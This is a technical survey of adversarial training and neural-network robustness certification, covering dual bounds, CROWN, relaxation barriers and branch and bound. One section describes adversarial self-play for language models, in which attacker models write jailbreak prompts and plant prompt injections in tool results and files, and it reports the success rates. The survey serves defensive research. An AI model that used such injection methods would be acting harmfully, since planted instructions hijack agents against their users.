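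Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers, which is too strong. Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so if we could compute the maximum cross-entropy over the allowed perturbations of each image, the average of these maxima divided by $\log 2$ would be a valid upper bound on the adversarial risk. An average of 0.069 would prove a risk below 10%. The bound may be loose, but the obstacle to a guarantee is computing the true maximum, which is infeasible for large networks, rather than the surrogate itself. The objection is stronger as a criticism of attacks, since the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly even when another is misclassified.

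Their repair gives the players different goals. For each incorrect class, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most favours that class over the correct one, then keeps the most damaging of these perturbations. If the searches were exact, the attacker would find an error whenever one existed. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images. The researchers compared this method with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using ten attack steps for both. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

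| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Separate goals | 44.3% | 44.1% |

The repair nearly eliminated robust overfitting in this experiment, but it made little difference if training stopped at the right moment. When used to test nine leading models trained by others, the new attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, with fewer steps and no restarts.

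Theorists also dispute whether minimising a surrogate loss under attack leads to the lowest possible error. Robey and colleagues cite two papers that say no convex surrogate has the required property, called calibration, for linear models. They also cite a third paper that challenges those two.

Weak duality compares the players' guarantees through a single expected loss that one minimizes and the other maximizes. The repaired game gives the players separate goals, so it has no such shared loss and weak duality does not apply. Solving the attacker's new problem exactly for each image would still certify the network on that image, but that proof would not need an equilibrium.

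### The same game with language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models against attackers that are also language models. The attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the defender responds. A reward model, another trained network, scores the exchange.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as a zero-sum game in which the defender tries to raise a score between −1 and 1 and the attacker tries to lower it. They count any score of at least zero as safe and assume that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. They prove that if the two players reach an equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The defender could refuse everything and get zero, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative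 score, the attacker would switch to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

When the defender's answers are random, this argument bounds only the average score for each prompt. A defender that scores 0.5 four times in five and −1 the rest of the time averages 0.2, but gives a harmful answer one time in five. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by treating the game as sequential, with the attacker moving first. In a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer, meaning one that scores at least zero, then every answer the defender might give is safe, because an optimal defender gives only the highest-scoring answers.

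That proof does not use the attacker. It assumes that the defender plays optimally at every prompt, and the result follows from that assumption alone. Training, however, can improve the defender only on the prompts used in training and on others to which the improvement generalises. Both theorems cover all prompts and define safety by the reward model's score, so a harmful answer that scores well counts as safe.

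Neither group says that training reaches the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues write that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice, and Wen and colleagues call it generally intractable for large language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3% on one benchmark and from 70.1% to 19.8% on another, as measured by the same reward model they had trained with. At the equilibrium in their theorem, the success rate would be zero, so the trained defender has not reached it.

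They nevertheless say the game was settling into an equilibrium late in training, because neither player was making much progress against the other. That shows only that this attacker, trained in this way, had stopped improving. An outside attack that spreads each request over several turns still succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

Attackers may also stop exploring and narrow to a few tactics, which in the matrix game amounts to dropping most of the rows. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that the attacker's prompts became less varied during joint training, and two recent remedies didn't prevent this. They warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender weak against new attacks. Liu and colleagues instead found more variety with joint training. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of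 the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned. The training algorithms and setups differed, so joint training alone doesn't seem to determine whether the attacker narrows.

Here too, researchers disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker rewarded for any bad outcome can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They show that an equilibrium exists if each player can choose its output for every input independently. A neural network can't do that, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

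*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest effort so far, in which OpenAI trained an attacker mainly for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. The attacker may alter one tool result or a few unprotected files, and can test its attempts on the defender a limited number of times. It trained against a population of defenders because with a single opponent it tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. The rewards were usually not zero-sum, since the defender also had to finish its original task.

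OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model at the time. In a recreation of scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. After the researchers corrected one grading error, the results also showed that the model had withstood every human-written attack from that competition. On types of attack and task held out from training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. These are large improvements over earlier models, but they were measured only against particular attackers. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content.

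### Why no dual bound follows

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can check a defender against every row of the matrix.

For images, a short description can replace the list. The ball around a 784-pixel image is a convex set defined by 1,568 linear inequalities, two for each pixel, and an optimisation method can handle all its points together. Prompts have no comparable description. There is no prompt halfway between two others, and in these games another language model classifies whether a rewritten prompt keeps its original intent. Probability distributions over prompts form a convex set, but each distribution has a coordinate for every prompt.

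The remaining method is search, which gives no upper bound on the harm. Liu and colleagues assume that a model that refuses everything scores zero on every prompt, so the value of their game to the defender is at least zero. This bound is guaranteed, but the only model it certifies is the one that refuses everything.

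## How does a dual solution certify one particular network?

After training, the defender's weights are fixed, but the attacker must still find the perturbation in the ball that minimizes the margin. If this problem is a linear program, as it is for a linear model, any feasible solution of its dual gives a lower bound on the margin, and a positive bound against every rival class certifies the input.

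### A linear model

Let the margin be $m(x+\delta) = b + w^\top(x+\delta)$. The attacker minimises $w^\top\delta$ subject to $\delta_i \le \varepsilon$ and $-\delta_i \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $i$. To bound this from below, give the two constraints on pixel $i$ the non-negative multipliers $p_i$ and $n_i$, chosen so that $n_i - p_i = w_i$. Then

$$n_i(\delta_i + \varepsilon) + p_i(\varepsilon - \delta_i) \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i\delta_i \ge -\varepsilon(n_i + p_i).$$

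Any such multipliers give a true bound. For a weight of 0.01, the pair $n_i = 0.03$, $p_i = 0.02$ shows that the pixel lowers the margin by at most $0.05\varepsilon$, while $n_i = 0.01$, $p_i = 0$ shows that it does so by at most $0.01\varepsilon$. The best pair always has one multiplier equal to zero, and then $n_i + p_i = |w_i|$. Adding up the pixels gives

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

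where $\|w\|_1$ is again the sum of the absolute weights. The attack on the linear classifier in the first section reaches this value exactly, so there is no duality gap.

Other threat models change only the norm. If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance, the Euclidean length of $w$ replaces $\|w\|_1$. For 784 weights of size 0.01 that length is 0.28, so an attacker who can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 1 can lower the margin by at most 0.28.

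### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Hidden ReLU units make the attacker's problem non-convex. Wong and Kolter turn it back into a linear program by loosening the constraints that tie each unit's output to its input. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the whole method:

$$m(x) = 0.4 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The clean input is $x = 0$ and the radius is 1. The margin is 0.4 for every $x$ up to 0, rises to 0.9 at $x = 0.5$, and stays there. The true minimum is therefore 0.4 and the network is robust. We can see this from a graph when there is one input, but not when there are 784, so we want a proof that doesn't need a graph.

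The method needs a range for each hidden unit's input. Here the first unit's input is $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the second unit's input is $x - 0.5$, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5. If a unit's range were entirely positive, the ReLU would pass the input through unchanged, and if it were entirely negative, the ReLU would output zero, so the unit would be linear in either case. Both units here are undecided, meaning that their ranges include both positive and negative values.

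For an undecided unit with input $a$ between $\ell$ and $u$ and output $h$, the graph of $h = \max(0, a)$ is a bent line. The relaxation replaces it with the triangle

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-\ell}(a - \ell),$$

which is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line. (Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact solver.) The example becomes

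$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & 0.4 + h_1 - h_2 \\
\text{subject to } & h_1 \ge 0,\quad h_1 \ge x,\quad h_1 \le \tfrac12(x+1), \\
& h_2 \ge 0,\quad h_2 \ge x - 0.5,\quad h_2 \le \tfrac14(x+1).
\end{aligned}$$

Every real input and the outputs it produces satisfy these constraints, so the minimum of the linear program is at or below the true minimum. If the linear program's minimum is positive, the input is certified.

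A proof takes two lines. Three quarters of $h_1 \ge 0$ plus one quarter of $h_1 \ge x$ gives $h_1 \ge x/4$. Subtracting the upper bound on $h_2$ leaves $h_1 - h_2 \ge -1/4$, and so

$$m(x) \ge 0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15.$$

This is the kind of proof Farkas's lemma describes. If some input had a margin of zero or less, the same multipliers would give $0.15 \le 0$. No multipliers give a bound above 0.15, because the point $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 0.25$ satisfies every constraint and has that value.

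### One free number per undecided unit

The quarter was a choice. In general we can put a share $\alpha$ of the weight on $h_1 \ge x$ and the rest on $h_1 \ge 0$, which gives $h_1 \ge \alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The bound is then

$$m(x) \ge 0.15 + (\alpha - 0.25)x \ge 0.15 - |\alpha - 0.25|.$$

| $\alpha$ | Proven lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 |
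| 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.60 |

Every row gives a valid lower bound on the network's margin, including the row with −0.60, but only values of $\alpha$ strictly between 0.10 and 0.40 certify the input. The rule that Wong and Kolter use in practice, $\alpha = u/(u-\ell)$, gives $\alpha = 1/2$ and a bound of −0.10, so the input stays undecided.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how large a ball we can certify. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x = 0$, the fixed rule proves a margin of $0.4 - \varepsilon/2$, which is positive for radii below 0.8. When the radius exceeds 0.5, the best $\alpha$ proves a margin of $0.65 - \varepsilon/2$, so it certifies radii below 1.3, although the network is correct at every radius.

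Choosing $\alpha$ is a zero-sum game in its own right. One player picks $\alpha$ to raise the bound $0.15 + (\alpha - 0.25)x$, and the other picks $x$ to lower it. Since the expression is linear in each, the extreme choices determine the game:

| | $x = -1$ | $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | −0.60 | 0.90 |

Neither row alone guarantees a positive number, but playing the second row a quarter of the time and the first row otherwise guarantees 0.15. The certificate for this network is therefore a mixed strategy in von Neumann's sense, over constraints rather than attacks or models. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the bound contains products of the $\alpha$ values from different layers, so it is no longer linear in all of them together.

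### The dual network

Wong and Kolter's main result is that a backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a proof for any depth, with no linear programming solver. Let the network have $K$ hidden layers, with

$$a_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad h_i = \max(0, a_i),$$

where $h_0$ is the perturbed input. The margin against one rival class is $w^\top h_K + b$.

The backward pass starts from the margin and works towards the input, keeping a linear lower bound all the way. Write $\hat\nu_{ij}$ for the bound's coefficient on the output of unit $j$ in layer $i$, and $\nu_{ij}$ for its coefficient on that unit's input. The pass begins with $\hat\nu_K = w$. At each unit it sets

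$$\nu_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the input is never positive,} \\ \hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if the input is never negative,} \\ \alpha_{ij}\,\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if the unit is undecided and } \hat\nu_{ij} \ge 0, \\ \dfrac{u_{ij}}{u_{ij}-\ell_{ij}}\,\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if the unit is undecided and } \hat\nu_{ij} < 0, \end{cases}$$

and then moves down a layer with $\hat\nu_{i-1} = W_i^\top \nu_i$. (Wong and Kolter give all these numbers the opposite sign.)

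Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, follows the same steps as the dual network except at undecided units, where it still multiplies by 0 or 1. In the dual network, if a larger output from an undecided unit would raise the margin, the attacker wants the output low, so the bound uses one of the two lower edges of the triangle, or a mix of them with share $\alpha_{ij}$. If a larger output would reduce the margin, the attacker wants it high, so the bound uses the upper edge and there is no share to choose.

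When the pass reaches the input, it has proved that the margin is at least

$$J = b + \sum_i \nu_i^\top b_i + \hat\nu_0^\top x - \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_0\|_1 - \sum_{\substack{\text{undecided},\\ \nu_{ij}<0}} |\ell_{ij}\,\nu_{ij}|.$$

Without its last two terms, this is a linear function with weights $\hat\nu_0$, evaluated at the clean input. The term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_0\|_1$ is the exact worst case for that linear function, just as in the linear model. The last sum is the penalty for using upper edges, which lie above the origin and so allow a unit a positive output even when its real output is zero. Lower edges pass through the origin, so they add no constant.

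In the example, $\hat\nu_1 = (1, -1)$ and $\nu_1 = (\alpha, -\tfrac14)$. The biases of the hidden units are 0 and −0.5, so they contribute 0.125. The coefficient on the input is $\alpha - \tfrac14$, and the second unit's upper edge costs $1.5 \times \tfrac14 = 0.375$. Altogether

$$J = 0.4 + 0.125 + 0 - |\alpha - 0.25| - 0.375 = 0.15 - |\alpha - 0.25|,$$

as before.

With more than two classes, there is one such bound, $J_j$, for each rival class $j$. Together they also bound the loss, which for cross-entropy is at most $\log\big(1 + \sum_j e^{-J_j}\big)$ anywhere in the ball. This is a certified loss, written $c(x)$ in the first section. In the two-class example, setting $\alpha = 1/4$ gives a certified loss of 0.62, compared with a true worst case of 0.51. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives 0.74, which is still a valid bound but is above $\log 2$, so it doesn't rule out an error.

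### Where the unit ranges come from

The triangles depend on the bounds $\ell$ and $u$, which must also be proved. For the first hidden layer, the linear formula gives them exactly, since each unit's input is a weighted sum of pixels. For the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat each unit's input like a margin. It is a linear function of the first layer's outputs, so a backward pass bounds it from below, and a pass for its negative bounds it from above. These bounds determine the second layer's triangles, which are then used to bound the third layer's inputs.

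The fixed rule for $\alpha$ multiplies $\hat\nu_{ij}$ by $u_{ij}/(u_{ij}-\ell_{ij})$ whatever its sign, so the whole backward pass is linear and one pass gives both ends of a range. Geometrically, the rule replaces the two lower edges with a single line parallel to the upper edge, so *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls it a parallel relaxation. But Wong and Kolter describe this stage as the part of the method that scales worst, because it has to send one vector through the network for every input dimension and another for every undecided unit. They considered this completely infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

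Loose input ranges can make certification fail. If we knew only that the second unit's input in the example lies between −2.5 and 1.5, instead of between −1.5 and 0.5, the upper edge would allow an output of 0.75 at $x = 0$. We could not then prove a margin above −0.35 with any choice of $\alpha$.

Interval arithmetic computes ranges with less work by letting every unit in a layer take its best or worst value independently of the others. Wong and Kolter compared it with the linear program on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. The true range of the first output over the ball was 1.81 to 1.85. The linear program's outer bound followed this range closely, but interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47. Even with good ranges, the triangles make the bound less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on the network.

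### Why compute the dual rather than the primal

A solver could instead search over the linear program's original variables, $x$, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Any point that satisfies the constraints is a relaxed attack, and its value is an upper bound on the program's minimum, but a certificate needs a lower bound. For example, the point $x = 0.5$, $h_1 = 0.5$, $h_2 = 0$ is feasible and has a value of 0.9, while the true minimum is 0.4.

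A relaxed attack isn't necessarily a real attack either. The optimal one has $x = 0$ and $h_2 = 0.25$, but at $x = 0$ the second unit's real output is 0 and the real margin is 0.4. With a radius of 1.5, the best relaxed attack has a value of −0.10, so it appears to fool the network, although no real input within that radius does. To learn about the network's weakness from such a point, one has to run its $x$ through the real network.

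The second unit's output of 0.25 is the average of 0, its output at $x = -1$, and 0.5, its output at $x = 1$. An attacker who chose between these inputs by tossing a coin would give the second unit this average output, but the first unit's average output would be 0.5 and the average margin 0.65. The relaxation lets the second unit take its average over the coin toss while the first unit takes its value at $x = 0$.

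A dual solution with any values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a proof, even if the search for those values stopped early or went badly. A poor choice of $\alpha$ understates the network's robustness, unlike a poor attack, which overstates it.

The multipliers can also come from any source, because checking them takes only a backward pass. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses a second neural network to propose them. One good set is enough to certify an input, so methods can be combined, with an input certified if any of them finds such a set. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run a fast verifier based on linear programming first, then a slower semidefinite one on the inputs that remain. For one MNIST network, the combination certified 36% of inputs in 72 minutes, while the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22%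 in 156 minutes, partly because it often failed to converge.

### Bound propagation is the same dual

Many later verifiers are described without reference to linear programs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses each activation between two straight lines. It then substitutes these lines into the formula for the output, layer by layer from last to first, until only a linear function of the input is left. The sign of each unit's coefficient determines whether CROWN uses the upper or the lower line.

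*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN and the earlier Fast-Lin method all perform the same dual network calculation on ReLU networks and differ only in how they choose $\alpha$. Fast-Lin uses the same fixed rule as Wong and Kolter. CROWN uses $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |\ell|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

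In experiments, CROWN's rule raised the average certified radius over Fast-Lin's by 19% to 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took about twice the computing time. The radii were still tiny. On the CIFAR-10 network, the certified change to each pixel rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, less than a quarter of the 2/255 that researchers commonly test.

A small area at each unit doesn't guarantee a good bound on the margin, though. In the example, $u$ and $|\ell|$ are equal for the first unit, so every $\alpha$ gives the same area. CROWN's tie-break picks $\alpha = 1$, which gives −0.60, the worst bound in the table. The best $\alpha$ depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, and a rule based on one unit at a time can't account for that.

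*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimises $\alpha$, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The method computes how $J$ changes with each $\alpha$, takes a small step in the direction that increases $J$, and resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. If we start the example at $\alpha = 0.5$ with steps of 0.05, the bound rises from −0.10 to −0.05, then 0, then 0.05. The third step certifies the input because it makes the bound positive.

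α-CROWN uses the same kind of projected gradient search as the standard attack, but over multipliers instead of pixels. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and α-CROWN gives an upper bound. Neither search is guaranteed to find its optimum in a deep network, but each bound holds wherever its search stops.

For fixed unit ranges, the best $\alpha$ values reach the same optimum as the linear program. But Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear programming solver, because the ranges of later units also depend on $\alpha$, so improving $\alpha$ narrows those ranges and shrinks the triangles. The solver uses fixed triangles, since treating the ranges as variables would make its problem non-linear. A solver that first found the best range for every hidden unit would give a bound at least as tight as α-CROWN's, but it would need two linear programs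 per unit.

Backward passes are also faster than linear programming solvers, because they run well on graphics processors and the solvers don't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say in *Beta-CROWN* that plain CROWN can be up to a few orders of magnitude faster than a solver.

### Multipliers for any activation function

The triangle is specific to the ReLU. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) use Lagrangian relaxation, which keeps the original non-convex problem and attaches multipliers to its equations instead of drawing a shape around the activation.

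In the example, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the inputs of the two units, and treat them as variables that can move freely within their ranges. The equations $a_1 = x$ and $a_2 = x - 0.5$ should hold, so we add $\mu_1(a_1 - x) + \mu_2(a_2 - x + 0.5)$ to the margin. For a real input both brackets are zero and the margin is unchanged. The minimum over all values of $x$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ in their ranges is therefore at or below the true minimum, whatever $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are. Written out, it is

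$$0.4 + 0.5\mu_2 - |\mu_1 + \mu_2| + \min_{-1 \le a_1 \le 1}\big[\max(0, a_1) + \mu_1 a_1\big] + \min_{-1.5 \le a_2 \le 0.5}\big[\mu_2 a_2 - \max(0, a_2)\big].$$

The problem has separated into subproblems with one variable each. With a ReLU, each minimum is at an end of the variable's range or at zero, so three evaluations are enough to find it.

Any real values of the multipliers give a valid lower bound on the margin. Setting both to zero gives −0.10, the same bound as interval arithmetic. A poor choice such as $\mu_1 = 3$, $\mu_2 = -5$ gives a much looser bound of −10.1. Setting $\mu_1 = -\tfrac14$ and $\mu_2 = \tfrac14$ gives 0.15 again.

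The same argument works for deeper networks, with a second set of multipliers for the equations that link each unit's output to its input. The bound is concave in all the multipliers, which are unconstrained, so a simple subgradient method can approach the best value without getting stuck at a local one. The bound is valid even if the method is stopped early. Dvijotham and colleagues contrast this with the dual network, which is generally non-convex in its free numbers. However, a single pass through the dual network already gives a usable bound and takes little enough computation to repeat at every training step.

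Using another activation function changes only the one-variable problems. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, the minimum is at an end of the range or at one of at most two points where the objective's slope is zero. The threat model can also change, as long as it is easy to minimise a linear function over the perturbations it allows. For example, if the attacker may alter at most $k$ pixels, one ranks the pixels by how much damage each can do and adds up the damage from the top $k$.

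On networks with smooth activations, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed their method 300 seconds for each image and rival class. Their upper bounds on the error rate nearly matched the error rates found by attacks when pixels could change by up to 2 levels on the 255-level scale. The semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues gave a useful bound only for the smallest model, which had 20 hidden units. CROWN can handle smooth activations by using tangents and chords as its bounding lines, which takes about 20% more computing time.

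This dual starts from the original problem rather than the relaxed one, but Dvijotham and colleagues show that for ReLU networks it can't prove more than the linear program. Salman and colleagues extend the result to other activations that act on one unit at a time. Each one-variable problem minimises a linear function of a unit's input and output over the bent line. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex shape containing it, which for the bent line is the triangle. With $\mu_2 = \tfrac14$, the minimum for the second unit is −0.375, at both $a_2 = -1.5$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, which are the two ends of the triangle's upper edge.

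*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) states that Dvijotham and colleagues' method converges to tighter bounds than propagation. This is true when propagation sets $\alpha$ by a fixed rule, but propagation with the best $\alpha$ values reaches the same optimum if both methods use the same unit ranges. The methods can still differ in how tight their bounds are before they converge. For example, *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) introduces another dual that turns any multipliers from Dvijotham and colleagues' method into a bound at least as tight.

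In the example, none of these methods can prove a lower bound above 0.15, although the true minimum is 0.4. The triangle relaxation causes this gap of 0.25, so better multipliers can't close it.

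## How much does the linear relaxation lose, and what recovers it?

Lower the constant in the one-input example from 0.4 to 0.2, so that the margin is

$$m(x) = 0.2 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The network is still robust, with a true minimum of 0.2. But every bound from the last section also drops by 0.2, so the best lower bound from the linear program is −0.05, and no choice of multipliers can settle whether the network is robust at this input.

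The whole loss of 0.25, called the relaxation gap, comes from the triangles, which still admit the point $x=0$, $h_1=0$, $h_2=0.25$. Taking the dual of the linear program adds no further loss, since the two have the same optimum. Dualising the original non-convex problem, as Dvijotham and colleagues do, also gives −0.05, but the same 0.25 is then called a duality gap.

We can recover what the relaxation loses by splitting the problem into two cases according to the sign of $x$, the input to the first hidden unit.

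If $x \le 0$, the first unit outputs 0. The second unit's input is at most −0.5, so it outputs 0 too, and the margin is exactly 0.2. If $x \ge 0$, the first unit outputs $x$. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its triangle relaxation gives $h_2 \le x/2$, and the margin is at least $0.2 + x - x/2 \ge 0.2$. Together, the two cases prove that the true minimum margin is 0.2.

All of the gain comes from the second unit's narrower range. With the old edge, $h_2 \le \tfrac14(x+1)$, both cases would still contain the bad point at $x=0$, and the lower bound on the margin would be only −0.05. Splitting on the second unit works even with the old triangles. For $x \le 0.5$, $h_2 = 0$ and the margin is at least 0.2, and for $x \ge 0.5$ the margin is at least 0.7. The choice of unit can therefore matter a lot. Branch and bound splits like this, bounds each case, and splits again wherever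 the bound is still negative.

### Why a short, exact dual is too much to hope for

A network with 300 undecided units has about $2\times10^{90}$ sign patterns. Branch and bound usually settles large groups of them at once, but probably no method can always avoid exponential growth in the work, because verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals (variables or their negations). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

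To turn a formula into a network, let pixel $x_i$ between 0 and 1 stand for variable $i$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal then has the value $x_i$ or $1-x_i$. Define

$$F(x) = \sum_i \big[x_i - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)\big] + \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max\big(0,\, 1 - \text{sum of the three literals}\big).$$

Each term of the first sum is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. When every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, the second sum equals the number of false clauses, so $F$ is 0 at a satisfying assignment. If no satisfying assignment exists, $F$ is at least 1 everywhere. In that case, rounding $x$ to the nearest assignment leaves at least one clause false. Before rounding, that clause's literals add up to $s$, the total distance its three pixels move, so $F \ge s + \max(0, 1-s) \ge 1$.

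Now let the margin be $F - \tfrac12$, the radius ½, and the clean input an image with every pixel at ½. The network is robust exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Salman and colleagues credit this hardness result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Weng and colleagues.

The linear program performs as badly as possible here, because its bound on the margin is −½ for every formula, satisfiable or not. The triangle for $\max(0, 2x_i-1)$ lets that unit's output rise to $x_i$, which makes the first sum zero. At the grey image every clause's literals add up to 1.5, so the second sum is zero too.

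If some linear program of moderate size were exact for every network, solving it or its dual would decide robustness in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. A successful attack is a short proof that a network is not robust. If every robust network also had a short proof of its robustness, even one that was hard to find, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. Complexity theorists generally expect that to be false. If they are right, any system of certificates will either leave some robust networks uncertified or need enormously long proofs for some of them.

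This concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built in much this way from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four verifiers settled all 100.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex relaxation of a single unit, so a method that relaxes units one at a time, using only the range of each unit's input, can't give a tighter bound than the linear program with the best possible ranges. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Wong and Kolter's dual network, to CROWN and to the multipliers of Dvijotham and colleagues.

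In 2019 it was unclear whether the fast methods were still far below the barrier. If they were, better multipliers would have been enough. To find out, the researchers used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some for robustness.

Solving the relaxation exactly gave only slightly better bounds than Wong and Kolter's fast method. Projected gradient descent gave upper bounds on the perturbation size a network can withstand, and these were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified lower bounds. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap. But where an exact solver could compute the true error, the certified error was well above it, so the relaxation itself was quite loose.

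A convex relaxation can overcome the barrier and give the exact minimum margin. In the one-input example, the triples $(x, h_1, h_2)$ that the network produces form a bent path with corners at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$. The smallest convex set containing this path is a tetrahedron, and the lowest margin on it is 0.2, the true minimum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding this set for a large network is no easier than the original verification problem. Practical methods therefore look for a few of its faces.

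### Constraints that tie units together

In the example, the first unit's input always exceeds the second's by 0.5, so $h_1 \ge h_2$. The relaxed attack has $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0.25$, which violates this inequality. Adding it to the linear program raises the optimum to 0.2.

In the dual, the new constraint gets a multiplier $\gamma$ of its own. We bound a share $\gamma$ of $h_1 - h_2$ below by 0 and the rest by −0.25, as before:

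$$m(x) \ge 0.2 - 0.25(1-\gamma), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Any $\gamma$ above 0.2 certifies the input.

A cutting plane is an inequality that every real output satisfies but the current relaxed optimum violates. Cutting planes are hard to choose because 10,000 units form about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN and α-CROWN, uses cutting planes, including some it derives from the cases it examines during branch and bound.

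It is also possible to get past the barrier one unit at a time, by using more than the range of the unit's input. Take a network with two inputs:

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \max(0, x_1+x_2) - \max(0, x_1-x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1.$$

The true minimum is 0.5. Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle relaxation allows $h_1 \le 1 + \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 \le 1 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$. At $x = (1, 0)$, the relaxation lets both units output 1.5, so the linear program gives a lower bound of only −0.5.

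But $x_1$ is at most 1, so $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ and a margin of at least 0.5, which is exact. The sharper inequality uses the limits on the two inputs separately, while the triangle's edge depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier adds them only as needed. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* builds two verifiers on them and reports that the faster one surpassed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

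### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues took a different route in 2018. A ReLU with input $a$ outputs either 0 or $a$, so we can describe it exactly by

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h(h-a) = 0.$$

The last condition multiplies variables together, so we put the number 1, all the inputs and all the hidden outputs into one vector $v$ and form the matrix $P = vv^\top$, which lists every product of two entries. The margin and all the constraints are linear in $P$. The only non-convex requirement left is that $P$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a vector with itself. The relaxation replaces this with the weaker requirement that $P$ have no negative eigenvalues.

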